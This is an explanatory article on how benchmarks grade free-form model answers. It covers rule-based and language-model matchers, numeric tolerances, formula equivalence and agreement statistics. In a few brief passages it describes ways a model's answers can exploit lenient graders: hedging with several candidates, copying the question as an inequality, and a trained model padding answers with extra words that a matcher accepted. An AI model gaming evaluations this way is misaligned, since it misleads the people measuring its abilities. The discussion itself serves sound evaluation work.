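# Grading free-form model answers by matching them to a reference answer

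## What a matching grader is asked to decide

A benchmark for language models is a collection of questions, each stored with an answer. Some benchmarks let the model answer in its own words, and because there can be thousands of questions and dozens of models, a program usually grades the answers. The program receives the question, the model's free-form text (the response) and the stored answer, which it treats as correct (the reference answer). It then decides whether the response and the reference answer mean the same thing. This is called matching, and the program or language model that does it is called a matcher.

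Three models are asked "Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?", and the reference answer is "carbon dioxide". They reply "CO2", "Carbon dioxide." and "Plants take in carbon dioxide from the air". All three are right, but the simplest matcher, which accepts only a string identical to the reference, rejects them all. The first response uses a chemical formula, the second has a capital letter and a full stop, and the third puts the answer in a sentence. Lower-casing the text and deleting punctuation would make only the second response match.

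### Matching and verification

Write $Q$ for the question, $r$ for the response and $a$ for the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, add one more object, the answer set $A_Q$, which contains every response that correctly answers $Q$. For the gas question it holds the three responses above and endlessly many others, so nobody can write the set down and look $r$ up in it. A grader can make one of two decisions instead:

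- Verification: $V(Q, r) = 1$ if $r \in A_Q$, and 0 otherwise.
- Matching: $M(Q, r, a) = 1$ if $r$ is equivalent to $a$ given $Q$, and 0 otherwise.

The extra argument $a$ changes what the grader has to know. A verifier must know, or work out, which gas plants absorb. A matcher only needs to know that "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" name one substance. In return, the matcher inherits every mistake in the reference answers. If the benchmark had stored "oxygen" by accident, a perfect matcher would accept "oxygen" and reject "CO2". (Which decision takes more computation varies from task to task.)

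A language model that grades without a reference answer, called a reference-free judge, is attempting verification. Grading with and without a reference can look almost identical in practice. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about perovskite solar cells, ran the same judge models with a precomputed answer and a rule for how far a number may deviate from it, and again with only the question and the response. When the judges graded 300 items a second time, they repeated their first verdict in 99.7% of cases with the reference answer and 97.3% without it. These figures measure only consistency, since a judge can repeat a wrong verdict every time.

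### Equivalence depends on the question

An equivalence relation is a relation with three properties: everything is equivalent to itself; if $x$ is equivalent to $y$, then $y$ is equivalent to $x$; and if $x$ is equivalent to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is equivalent to $z$. Any such relation sorts its objects into non-overlapping groups called equivalence classes. In grading, an equivalence class is a group of answers that count as the same answer in different forms. For example, "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" belong to one class, and "oxygen" and "O2" belong to another.

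No single relation between an answer and the reference counts as a match for every question. Suppose that diplomats signed a treaty in Paris. The answers "Paris" and "the French capital" match if the question is "Where was it signed?", because both pick out the same place, but not if it is "What is the city's name?", because the second answer is a description rather than a name. In a real example from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* by Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), "secondary school" is equivalent to "secondary school teachers" only because the question asked which types of teachers are retiring the most. Sometimes the grader also needs the passage the question is about. In another of the paper's examples, the reference answer was "women" and the answer given was "Queen Bees", which makes sense only to someone who has read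 the passage and knows that Nikola Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor.

A matcher needs to see the question more for some tasks than for others. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a matcher, once with the question in its input and once without. Removing the question lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a text passage, and from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy on mathematics stayed at 93.9%, presumably because a matcher can tell whether two numbers are equal without knowing the problem.

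Strictly speaking, many graders in use don't compute an equivalence relation. Bulian and colleagues asked human raters whether a response could replace the reference answer, meaning that it keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. When asked why Warsaw's flora is rich in species, one system gave the city's location on the border of several big floral regions, while the reference answer was only "location". That response deserves full credit. If the two were swapped, "location" would leave out relevant information, so the relation isn't symmetric. Numerical tolerances aren't transitive either, since a 1% tolerance accepts 101 for 100 and 102 for 101, but not 102 for 100. For short factual answers, treating matching as an equivalence relation is still close enough to be useful.

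### Extract, normalise, compare

Every matcher has three things to do: find the final answer in the response, bring it into a standard form, and compare it with the reference answer. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write these steps as functions. An extraction function $\varepsilon(Q, r)$ scores every candidate answer in the response for how well it suits the question and keeps the best one. A normalisation function $\Phi$ then rewrites an answer in its canonical form, one standard way of writing it, so that equivalent answers become identical strings. For mathematical expressions, $\Phi$ repairs small syntax errors, unifies notation, simplifies the algebra and makes the units consistent. The matcher accepts the response if

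$$\Phi(\varepsilon(Q, r)) = \Phi(a).$$

Ordinary prose has no canonical form that a program can compute, so for natural-language answers Chen and colleagues replace the equality test with a similarity score that must reach a threshold. A rule-based matcher carries out the three tasks in separate pieces of code. A model-based matcher may read the whole response and do them all in one pass, but it can still get any of them wrong.

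Extraction fails when the matcher can't find an answer that is present. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told models to end with the words "Final answer:" followed by the answer. When asked "What is the ISA?", a small Llama model began correctly with "The ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis" and described it in a full sentence, but left out "Final answer:". The program searching for those words found nothing, so a correct response scored zero. Language models make extraction errors too. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, used one to extract final answers, and a check of 100 cases found one clear error, in which the extractor missed that the model under test had revised part of its answer midway.

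Some evaluations count such cases. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests compact models on mathematics, records "extraction failure" separately from "wrong answer", although both lower the model's accuracy.

Normalisation fails when the matcher extracts the right text but doesn't recognise its form. In another case from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the reference answer was 45 and the model wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a LaTeX command that draws a box around the number. The matcher treated the boxed 45 and the plain 45 as different answers. Chen and colleagues mention "one hundred" and "100" as another pair that rule-based tools have difficulty matching.

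Comparison can fail even when both answers are clean and short. One question in Bulian and colleagues' data is about the believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problems. The reference answer is "NP is not equal to co-NP", and a system replied "P is not equal to NP". That is a different statement, but it scores 0.84 out of 1 on word overlap with the reference answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) sets its threshold for a correct answer at 0.8, so its rule would mark this response correct.

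The step that causes the most grading errors varies with the model and the task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 models on 15 tasks and compared a rule-based matcher with a large language model's labels, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On mathematics, the rules lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 30.4 percentage points, 29.0 of them because of failed extraction. Gemma-3 27B lost 28.7 points on questions about a passage, with almost no extraction failures. It followed the format, but its answers were often too wordy for the comparison step.

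### Two kinds of error, and Scott's π

A false rejection is a correct response that the matcher grades as wrong, like the boxed 45. A false acceptance is a wrong response that it grades as correct, like the answer about P and NP. To measure how often a matcher makes these errors, researchers have people grade a sample of the same responses and compare the verdicts.

The obvious summary is the percentage of verdicts that agree, and it flatters bad graders. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. A "matcher" that accepts everything without reading it then agrees with the human grader 80% of the time. Scott's π corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

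$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $m$ is the share of responses marked correct, averaged over the two graders. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. Consider a matcher with these verdicts on 100 responses:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: accept | 74 | 6 |
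| Matcher: reject | 6 | 14 |

The two graders agree on 88 responses, so $P_o = 0.88$. Each marks 80 as correct, so $m = 0.8$ and $P_e = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. That gives $\pi = 0.20 / 0.32 \approx 0.63$, well below the raw agreement of 88%. The grader that accepts everything scores about −0.11.

The same gap appears in real data. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-3 8B agreed with human annotators well over 80% of the time, but its π was only 0.59. Chandak and colleagues also prefer π to the better-known Cohen's κ because, for a fixed level of agreement, κ rises as the two graders' overall shares of "correct" move apart. A matcher shouldn't score higher for being far too strict or too lenient.

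Even so, π does not show whether the matcher's errors bias the model's measured accuracy. In the example, the two kinds of error cancel, so the measured accuracy of 80% is exactly right. If all 12 errors were false rejections, π would rise slightly, to 0.69, but the measured accuracy would fall to 68%. The counts of false acceptances and false rejections are therefore both worth reporting.

### From exact match to language models

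The difficulty is older than language models. Bulian and colleagues recount that the organisers of a large question-answering evaluation in 2000 approximated correctness with string patterns, and conceded that a program could hardly tell whether a difference between two strings mattered. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, used the two measures that became standard. Exact match ignores punctuation and articles, and accepts a response that is otherwise identical to any one of the reference answers. Token F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers.

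On the gas question, token F1 gives 0.5 to the wrong answer "carbon monoxide", 0.44 to the correct sentence "Plants take in carbon dioxide from the air", and 0 to "CO2". People also scored poorly under these rules. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against the others', only 77.0% matched exactly, and most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "movement of the" before "monsoon trough".

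Exact match was tolerable when systems copied short phrases from a passage, but it became unreliable once they wrote sentences. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on 301 factual questions. Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% according to human graders.

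With multiple choice, the grader only has to compare letters, but the model has to pick from a list, which is a different task from answering. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions. It chose correctly 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options per question, where guessing gives 10%.

The other option was to have a language model do the matching. Bulian and colleagues trained one on human judgements of equivalence. Kamalloo and colleagues showed InstructGPT the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the response was correct. InstructGPT accepted 30 long answers that contained unsupported claims and that human graders had marked wrong, and Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation. Two years later, however, Chandak and colleagues found that recent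 models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. *SanSi* (2026), which introduces a model of that name, is an example of current practice. A language model is given the question, the reference answers and the response, and labels the response correct, partial, hedged (several candidate answers, one of them right) or wrong, and only responses labelled correct count.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* still uses some word matching, since it also accepts any reasonably short response that contains the reference answer word for word. That rule would mark "Not carbon dioxide but oxygen" as correct for the gas question.

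### One class of correct answers, or several

A perfect matcher can still grade wrongly if the reference answers are incomplete. One of Kamalloo and colleagues' questions was what Beijing used to be called. The reference answer was "Peking", and a system replied "Jicheng", another former name. Neither name is a paraphrase of the other, so the correct answers fall into at least two equivalence classes, and the benchmark had a reference answer for only one. A strict matcher has to reject "Jicheng". A language model may accept it by drawing on knowledge of the city's history, but it is then verifying the answer rather than matching it to the reference.

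Matching therefore needs one of two things: a question whose correct answers all fall into a single equivalence class, or a reference answer for each class. If the reference answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are all correct and cover every class in $A_Q$, then

$$V(Q, r) = \max_i M(Q, r, a_i),$$

and matching gives the same verdict as verification. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, worked with school answers of the single-class kind. The dataset defines a correct answer as a paraphrase of the reference answer, and since paraphrasing is transitive, they could treat any two correct answers to a question as paraphrases of each other and train a model on the pairs.

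Where several classes are possible, benchmark builders can restrict the questions or extend the references. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half of their material. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) uses a list of reference answers, and a response needs to match only one. If none matches, the grader verifies the response using a note of facts from Wikipedia. No list of reference answers can cover a request like "Name an odd number", which has infinitely many classes.

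## Numbers, units and formulas: comparison by rules

Rule-based matchers for numbers and formulas compare answers by calculation, so they can match the response "72 km/h" to the reference answer "20 m/s" even though the strings have little in common. They first parse each answer, turning its text into an object that a program can compute with. They then convert both quantities to a common unit and check whether the numbers agree within a tolerance. If the answers contain variables, they test whether the two formulas are always equal.

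### From text to a number

Parsing causes much of the trouble. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used library for grading mathematics, first searches the response for an answer, trying very specific formats before general ones. If a format occurs several times, it starts with the last occurrence, presumably because models tend to end with their conclusion. It then removes layout commands and repairs common errors in LaTeX, the markup language in which models usually write formulas. Finally, it converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

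Hugging Face's own ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard, used a cruder matcher until early 2025. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists some of its mistakes. The matcher found no answer in "100%", and it reduced $2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0$ to the number 0. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the average model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put a box around the answer and the old matcher couldn't read it. The regrading also changed the top 20 considerably.

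For the speed, parsing gives the number 72 and the unit km/h. A kilometre is 1,000 metres and an hour is 3,600 seconds, so

$$72\ \text{km/h} = 72 \times \frac{1000\ \text{m}}{3600\ \text{s}} = 20\ \text{m/s}.$$

With a relative tolerance $\tau$, the matcher accepts a number $r$ for the reference $a$ if

$$|r - a| \le \tau\,|a|.$$

With a tolerance of 1% and a reference answer of 20 m/s, the matcher accepts anything from 19.8 to 20.2 m/s, which is 71.28 to 72.72 km/h. The response "72 km/h" passes with no error, while "71 km/h" fails because it is 19.72 m/s, 1.4% too low.

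Some matchers delete units instead of converting them. Math-Verify, for example, turns "10 cm" into 10. If the reference answer is 20 m/s, a matcher that does this rejects the correct response "72 km/h" because 72 is not 20. It also accepts "20 km/h", which is about 5.6 m/s. Deleting units is safe only if the question specifies the unit and the response uses it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two more pairs that rule-based matchers get wrong: "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and 45° and $\pi/4$. A converter can handle the angles by treating the degree sign as a factor of $\pi/180$, since $45 \times \pi/180 = \pi/4$.

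### What a tolerance of 1% allows

A relative tolerance on a speed doesn't depend on the unit. Converting from m/s to km/h multiplies both the error and the reference by 3.6, so their ratio stays the same. The unit does matter for temperatures, because the Celsius and Kelvin scales have different zero points. A 1% tolerance is a quarter of a degree for a reference of 25 °C, but about 3 degrees if the same temperature is written as 298.15 K.

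For temperatures and quantities on logarithmic scales, an absolute tolerance with a unit, such as "within 0.5 °C", is safer than a percentage. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the reference is 25 °C and the response is 27 °C. In kelvins the error is 2 out of 298.15, or 0.7%, so the matcher accepts the response. In degrees Celsius it is 2 out of 25, or 8%, so the matcher rejects it. If the reference is 0 °C, a 1% tolerance in Celsius allows no error. Logarithmic scales have a similar problem. An error of 1% at pH 7 is 0.07, which corresponds to a 17% error in hydrogen ion concentration.

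The converter also has to treat temperatures and temperature changes differently. A reading of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a rise of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K. Both answers are written as "10 °C", so the converter needs the question to select the right conversion.

Rule-based matchers can also reject rounded answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected correct responses that a rule-based matcher had rejected. One gave 85.71 for 600/7, an error of 0.005%, and another gave 1.3% for 1.27%, an error of 2.4%. A 1% tolerance would accept 85.71 but still reject 1.3%, although that is the right value to two significant figures. Whether 1.3% should be accepted depends on how much precision the question asks for.

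### Comparing two formulas

Matchers usually try quick tests on formulas before slower ones. A quick test can check whether the strings are identical, or whether the expressions differ only in order, like $a + b$ and $b + a$. If these tests fail, the matcher can subtract one formula from the other and simplify. For example, if the reference is $(x+y)^3$ and the response is $x^3 + 3x^2y + 3xy^2 + y^3$, expanding the reference gives the same four terms, so the difference is 0 and the matcher accepts the response.

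A contributor to *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, a mailing-list discussion, recommends subtracting one formula from the other before simplifying. This is a stronger test than simplifying each formula separately and comparing the results, because simplification doesn't always lead to a canonical form. A program might leave $x(x+1)$ factored and $x^2 + x$ multiplied out, and then find two different strings. With the difference $x(x+1) - x^2 - x$, it only has to reach 0.

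Simplification can be slow, and no program can decide for every pair of formulas whether they are equal. Wolfram's documentation therefore describes *PossibleZeroQ*, a function that tests whether an expression is zero, as quick but not always accurate.

The alternative is to replace the variables with random numbers and evaluate both formulas. Suppose the reference is still $(x+y)^3$ but the response is $x^3 + y^3$, a common beginner's mistake. At $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, the reference is $7^3 = 343$ and the response is $8 + 125 = 133$. One point where the values differ is enough to prove that the formulas differ. If the values had agreed, the formulas might still have been different, because two different formulas can happen to have the same value at a particular point.

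For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma puts a limit on this bad luck. Let $p$ be the difference between two polynomials that are not equal, and let $d$ be its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. The matcher draws a value for each variable, independently and uniformly, from a finite set of numbers $S$. Then

$$\Pr[\,p = 0 \text{ at the random point}\,] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

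With a single variable, the bound holds because a polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, so at most $d$ of the $|S|$ choices can make it zero. The lemma extends the same bound to any number of variables.

In the example,

$$p = (x+y)^3 - (x^3 + y^3) = 3xy(x+y),$$

so $d = 3$. If $S$ contains the digits 0 to 9, the bound is 3/10. The true probability is a little lower. The product is zero only if $x$ or $y$ is 0, which is the case for 19 of the 100 possible pairs, so the matcher accepts the wrong formula 19% of the time. That is far too often, but a larger set cures it. Drawing from the numbers 0 to 999,999 lowers the bound to 3 in a million, and requiring agreement at a second independent point lowers it to 9 in a million million.

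A correct response always passes this test if the arithmetic is exact. Ordinary computer decimals are not exact, so two equal formulas can give results that differ in the last digits. One remedy is to calculate in a finite field, for example by keeping only remainders after division by a large prime number. The contributor to the SymPy discussion traces this idea to a program that W. A. Martin wrote around 1968 and to similar work by Gaston Gonnet.

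The bound doesn't cover functions such as sines and square roots. For example, $x$ and $x + \sin(\pi x)$ agree at every integer, so a matcher that tests only integers can't distinguish them. In *Equivalence test*, Čertík and Meurer (2015) discuss a test for SymPy that draws random fractions because integers alone could hide a difference. The range of the test points also matters. $\sqrt{x^2}$ equals $x$ only when $x$ isn't negative, so the two match only if the question rules out negative values of $x$.

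Both methods also depend on the parser. One of Huang and colleagues' problems is to find the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon cross. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, which denotes the number of ways to choose 4 things out of $n$. A rule-based matcher rejected the response $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, although the two are equal. A parser that doesn't know the notation reads $C_n^4$ as a variable $C_n$ raised to the fourth power.

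### An audit of four matchers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested matchers without asking anyone to grade responses. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, about 40% of them synthetic, using 43 fixed transformations. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop, can't change an answer's meaning, so a matcher that rejects the result has made a false rejection. Others, such as adding 1 to a number, always change the meaning, so a matcher that accepts the result has made a false acceptance. Four matcher configurations produced 307,420 verdicts on these rewrites.

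| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade: strings, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, looking for LaTeX | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, looking for plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

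Most of Math-Verify's failures were unrelated to mathematics. For example, when looking for LaTeX, it accepted a plain one-half but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The cascade, a generic design that Xin included for comparison, never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it could parse, but it failed to parse 12.7% of equivalent rewrites and gave no verdict on them.

The 53.8% should be interpreted with care because Xin tested Math-Verify's two ways of finding an answer separately, whereas Hugging Face recommends using them together on responses unless the output format is controlled. Still, the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the equivalent pairs, so picking the wrong one will greatly change the measured accuracy. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four percentages don't cover exactly the same tests. Without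 the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%. Real responses don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the audit is better at finding defects than at predicting how many points a model will lose to them.

The cascade also made false acceptances, and they followed an exact pattern. It accepts any number within a relative tolerance of $10^{-4}$, or 0.01%, of the reference. If the reference is a positive whole number $N$ and the response is $N + 1$, the relative error is $1/N$, and

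$$\frac{1}{N} \le \frac{1}{10{,}000} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad N \ge 10{,}000.$$

The response 5,001 fails against a reference of 5,000 because it is off by 0.02%, while 10,001 passes against 10,000 because it is off by only 0.01%. In Xin's tests, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below this threshold and accepted all 206 at or above it. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% is therefore the share of test references at or above the threshold. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

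At a reference of one million, the same tolerance allows an error of 100. That may be fine for a length in metres, but not for a count. There are 12,650 ways to choose 4 people out of 25, so 12,651 is wrong, even though it is off by less than 0.01%. A matcher could require exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number, but the 20 in "20 m/s" is also a whole number, and a tolerance makes sense there. The benchmark therefore has to record whether each number is a count or a measurement.

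### Error rates on real responses

Studies of real responses usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and it falls with false acceptances. Recall is the share of correct responses that the matcher accepts, and it falls with false rejections. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic graders that supply the reward for training models by reinforcement learning. They conclude that rule-based matchers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers.

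Much of the evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who ran three rule-based matchers on responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. They compared the matchers' verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after checking that GPT-4o agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples. Precision was at least 0.99 on every dataset. Average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the matcher, so between 7% and 14% of correct responses were marked wrong. On a collection of questions from a wider range of fields, including physics and finance, precision was still at least 0.98, but recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

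Recall also fell as the tested models became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. If so, rule-based matching understates the gap between strong and weak models.

Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 responses to mathematics problems that a rule-based matcher called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. A check of 200 by hand found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, whereas Huang and colleagues' results for mathematics are shares of correct responses, so it does not show that Prime Verifier performed worse. Suppose a matcher accepts 900 of 1,000 responses, all of them correct, and 38.5% of its 100 rejections are mistakes. It has then missed about 39 of 939 correct responses, which gives a recall of 96%.

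Recall also depends heavily on the choice of problems. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based matchers on 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had gathered because they are hard to grade or hard to solve. The matchers recognised 10.1%, 38.6% and 68.4% of the correct responses, with precision of at least 96%. These recall figures are close to a worst case, and recall should be higher on an ordinary mathematics benchmark.

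Rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, so a second grader only has to check the rejections. When Huang and colleagues gave the rejected responses to a small language model, recall on mathematics rose by about 3 points with little loss of precision.

### Careless code and difficult answer types

Many of these failures come from careless programming. A full stop, a line break, a box around the answer or "k = 1" in place of "1" doesn't change the answer's value, and a few lines of code can handle these differences. Deleting units and applying one tolerance to every number are design mistakes that take more work to fix, because someone has to store the unit and the permitted error with each reference answer.

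Other failures come from the type of answer, and cleaning up the text won't fix them. The string "(1, 2)" can be a point or the interval between 1 and 2. The order of the numbers matters for a point, but a question with two solutions should accept them in either order. *MARIO Eval* (2024), a toolkit for grading mathematics, therefore identifies the type of answer first and then applies a comparison made for that type.

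How much this matters depends on the benchmark. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals when looking for LaTeX, but these rejections made up less than 4% of its failures because the test contained few sets and intervals. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the new matcher raised scores most in algebra, by 8.27 points on average, and Hugging Face believes sets and matrices were the main reason.

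The right verdict is unclear when the reference is an interval and the response is an inequality. Xu and colleagues count $k < -5$ as correct when the reference is $(-\infty, -5)$, and list its rejection as an error. Math-Verify rejects such a response on purpose, although it accepts an interval when the reference is an inequality. Its rule prevents a model from getting credit for copying the question. Asked to "Solve $2k + 10 < 0$", a model could answer $2k + 10 < 0$, which describes the right set of numbers without solving anything. The rule also rejects $k < -5$, but users can switch it off.

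Families of solutions with a free parameter are harder still to compare. The equation $\tan x = 1$ has the solutions $\pi/4 + k\pi$ for every whole number $k$, and the response $5\pi/4 + n\pi$ describes the same solutions. But the difference between the two formulas is $(k - n - 1)\pi$, which is zero only when $n = k - 1$, so random values for $k$ and $n$ will usually give different numbers. The matcher has to show instead that for every $k$ some $n$ gives the same solution, and that for every $n$ some $k$ does. Xu and colleagues found a response that was rejected although it differed from the reference only in calling the parameter $n$ instead of $k$.

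An arbitrary constant needs another test. Integrating $2 \sin x \cos x$ gives $\sin^2 x + C$, but $-\cos^2 x + C$ is equally correct, since the two expressions differ by 1 and $C$ absorbs the difference. The matcher can differentiate both answers and compare the results. Choosing the right test requires knowing that $k$ stands for any whole number and $C$ for any constant, which the formulas alone don't specify.

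## Paraphrases: comparison by a language model

Suppose a question asks how carbon dioxide enters a plant. The reference answer is "through the stomata" and the response is "through tiny holes in the leaf". The two share hardly any words, and no formula converts one into the other. Matching them requires knowing that stomata are small pores in leaves. Evaluators therefore use a language model to match answers written in ordinary words.

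### What the matcher receives and returns

The researchers behind *SanSi* trained a small language model to answer questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and then had to grade its answers to 3,000 test questions. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, as the matcher. For each answer, Claude received the question, the reference answer and the answer to check, but not the paragraphs. The prompt defines four labels and asks for the label alone:

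- Correct: the answer gives the reference answer or an equivalent. Other wording, abbreviations and extra detail such as a date or a title are fine, as long as nothing contradicts the reference answer.
- Partial: the answer gives only part of the reference answer, or is too broad or too narrow to identify it. The prompt's examples are a surname alone, and a country where the question asks for a city.
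- Hedged: the answer lists several different candidates, one of which matches.
- Wrong: anything else.

Chandak and colleagues wrote a prompt that instructs the matcher to output 1 (match) or 0 (no match). A response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference answer. It may be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers may differ by less than 1%. The matcher can reason before giving its verdict, which it puts between two tags so that a program can find it. The prompt also tells the matcher to judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct, presumably so that the matcher relies on the reference answer rather than its own.

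### Extra detail, partial names and several answers at once

Suppose the question is "Who discovered penicillin?" and the reference answer is "Alexander Fleming". Applied literally, the two sets of rules lead to these verdicts:

| Response | Rules in *SanSi* | Rules of Chandak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sir Alexander Fleming, in 1928 | Correct | Match |
| Alexander Fleming, in 1950 | Correct | Match |
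| Fleming | Partial | Unclear |
| A Scottish bacteriologist | Partial | No match |
| Alexander Fleming or Howard Florey | Hedged | Unclear |
| I don't know | Wrong | No match |

The date 1950 is false, but it doesn't contradict a reference answer that consists only of a name. To reject the response, a matcher needs information about when Fleming made the discovery, so it is verifying the response rather than matching it to the reference. If false additions should lower a model's score, the reference answer has to include the relevant facts, or the evaluation needs a separate check for false additions.

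A surname is enough to identify the discoverer of penicillin, but not the author of *Jane Eyre*, since three Brontë sisters wrote novels. Under the rules in *SanSi*, a surname alone never gets full credit, so the grader doesn't have to decide whether it is enough. Under the other prompt, a strict matcher rejects "Fleming" because it omits part of the reference answer, while a matcher that considers the question will probably accept it.

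The easiest way to exploit a lenient prompt is to give several answers. Chandak and colleagues allow a response to contain "additional possible correct answers". If a response adds Florey as a discoverer of penicillin, applying this rule correctly requires the knowledge that he helped turn penicillin into a drug but didn't discover it. A matcher can apply the "hedged" label without that knowledge.

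Neither prompt mentions refusals, so "I don't know" gets the same verdict as a confident wrong name. This is fine for measuring accuracy, but measuring how often a model says it doesn't know requires another label.

Even detailed rules can conflict. The response "Fleming, I think, or perhaps Florey" names two candidates, which suggests the label "hedged". But that label requires one of them to match, and a surname alone counts only as "partial". The prompt doesn't specify which label takes precedence. In *SanSi* this doesn't affect accuracy, because only "correct" earns credit. With a prompt that allows only 1 or 0, the same ambiguity could change the score.

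### A reworded prompt as a check

If the wording of a prompt leaves room for interpretation, a different wording might produce different grades. *SanSi* tested this on 500 answers by having Claude grade them again with the instructions rephrased and the answer placed before the question. Claude gave the same label in 97.4% of cases and made the same decision on whether the answer was "correct" in 98.0%.

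The researchers also checked cases where the right verdict was obvious. Claude accepted all 9,144 answers that matched the reference exactly and rejected all 499 answers that they had moved to a different question. So the grader was neither careless nor very sensitive to the wording. But these checks can't reveal a mistake that Claude makes under both wordings, because no person graded the same answers.

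Whether training appeared to improve the small model depended on the matcher. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 52.1% according to Claude's grades, but went from 32.5% to 32.2% by exact match. The model had learned to add words, for example by answering "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". The share of answers that contained the reference answer plus other words rose from 2.0% to 17.5%, and Claude accepted 95.6% of them.

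### Agreement on mathematics problems

The best evidence on how well language models match answers to a reference comes from Chandak and colleagues, who compared this method with judges that see no reference answer and with multiple choice. They began with the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset, because a program can grade the answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer the problems, and treated the verdicts of Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based matcher, as correct.

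Scott's π can be turned into a limit on the share of verdicts that differ from the true ones. With $m$ again the average share of responses marked correct, $1 - P_e = 2m(1-m)$, which is at most 1/2. Therefore

$$1 - P_o = (1-\pi)\cdot 2m(1-m) \le \frac{1-\pi}{2}.$$

| Grader | Scott's π | Differing verdicts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 as matcher | 0.98 | 1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B as matcher | 0.97 | 1.5% |
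| DeepSeek V3 as reference-free judge | 0.72 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, one option at a time | 0.43 | 28.5% |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 | 37% |
| Multiple choice, most probable option | 0.07 | 46.5% |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, almost 400 times as many as the smaller matcher. But without the reference answer, DeepSeek V3 agreed with the true verdicts much less often than the smaller matcher did when given the reference answer.

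Ordinary multiple choice did badly mainly because it gave credit too easily. In 85% of the grading errors it produced, Qwen2.5-7B had chosen the right option for a problem that it failed to solve without options. In the version with one option at a time, the model judges whether each option is correct, and gets credit only if it accepts the right one and rejects all the others. This version put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but more than a quarter of its individual verdicts were wrong. In the last version, the grader calculates which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, so the model never writes an answer.

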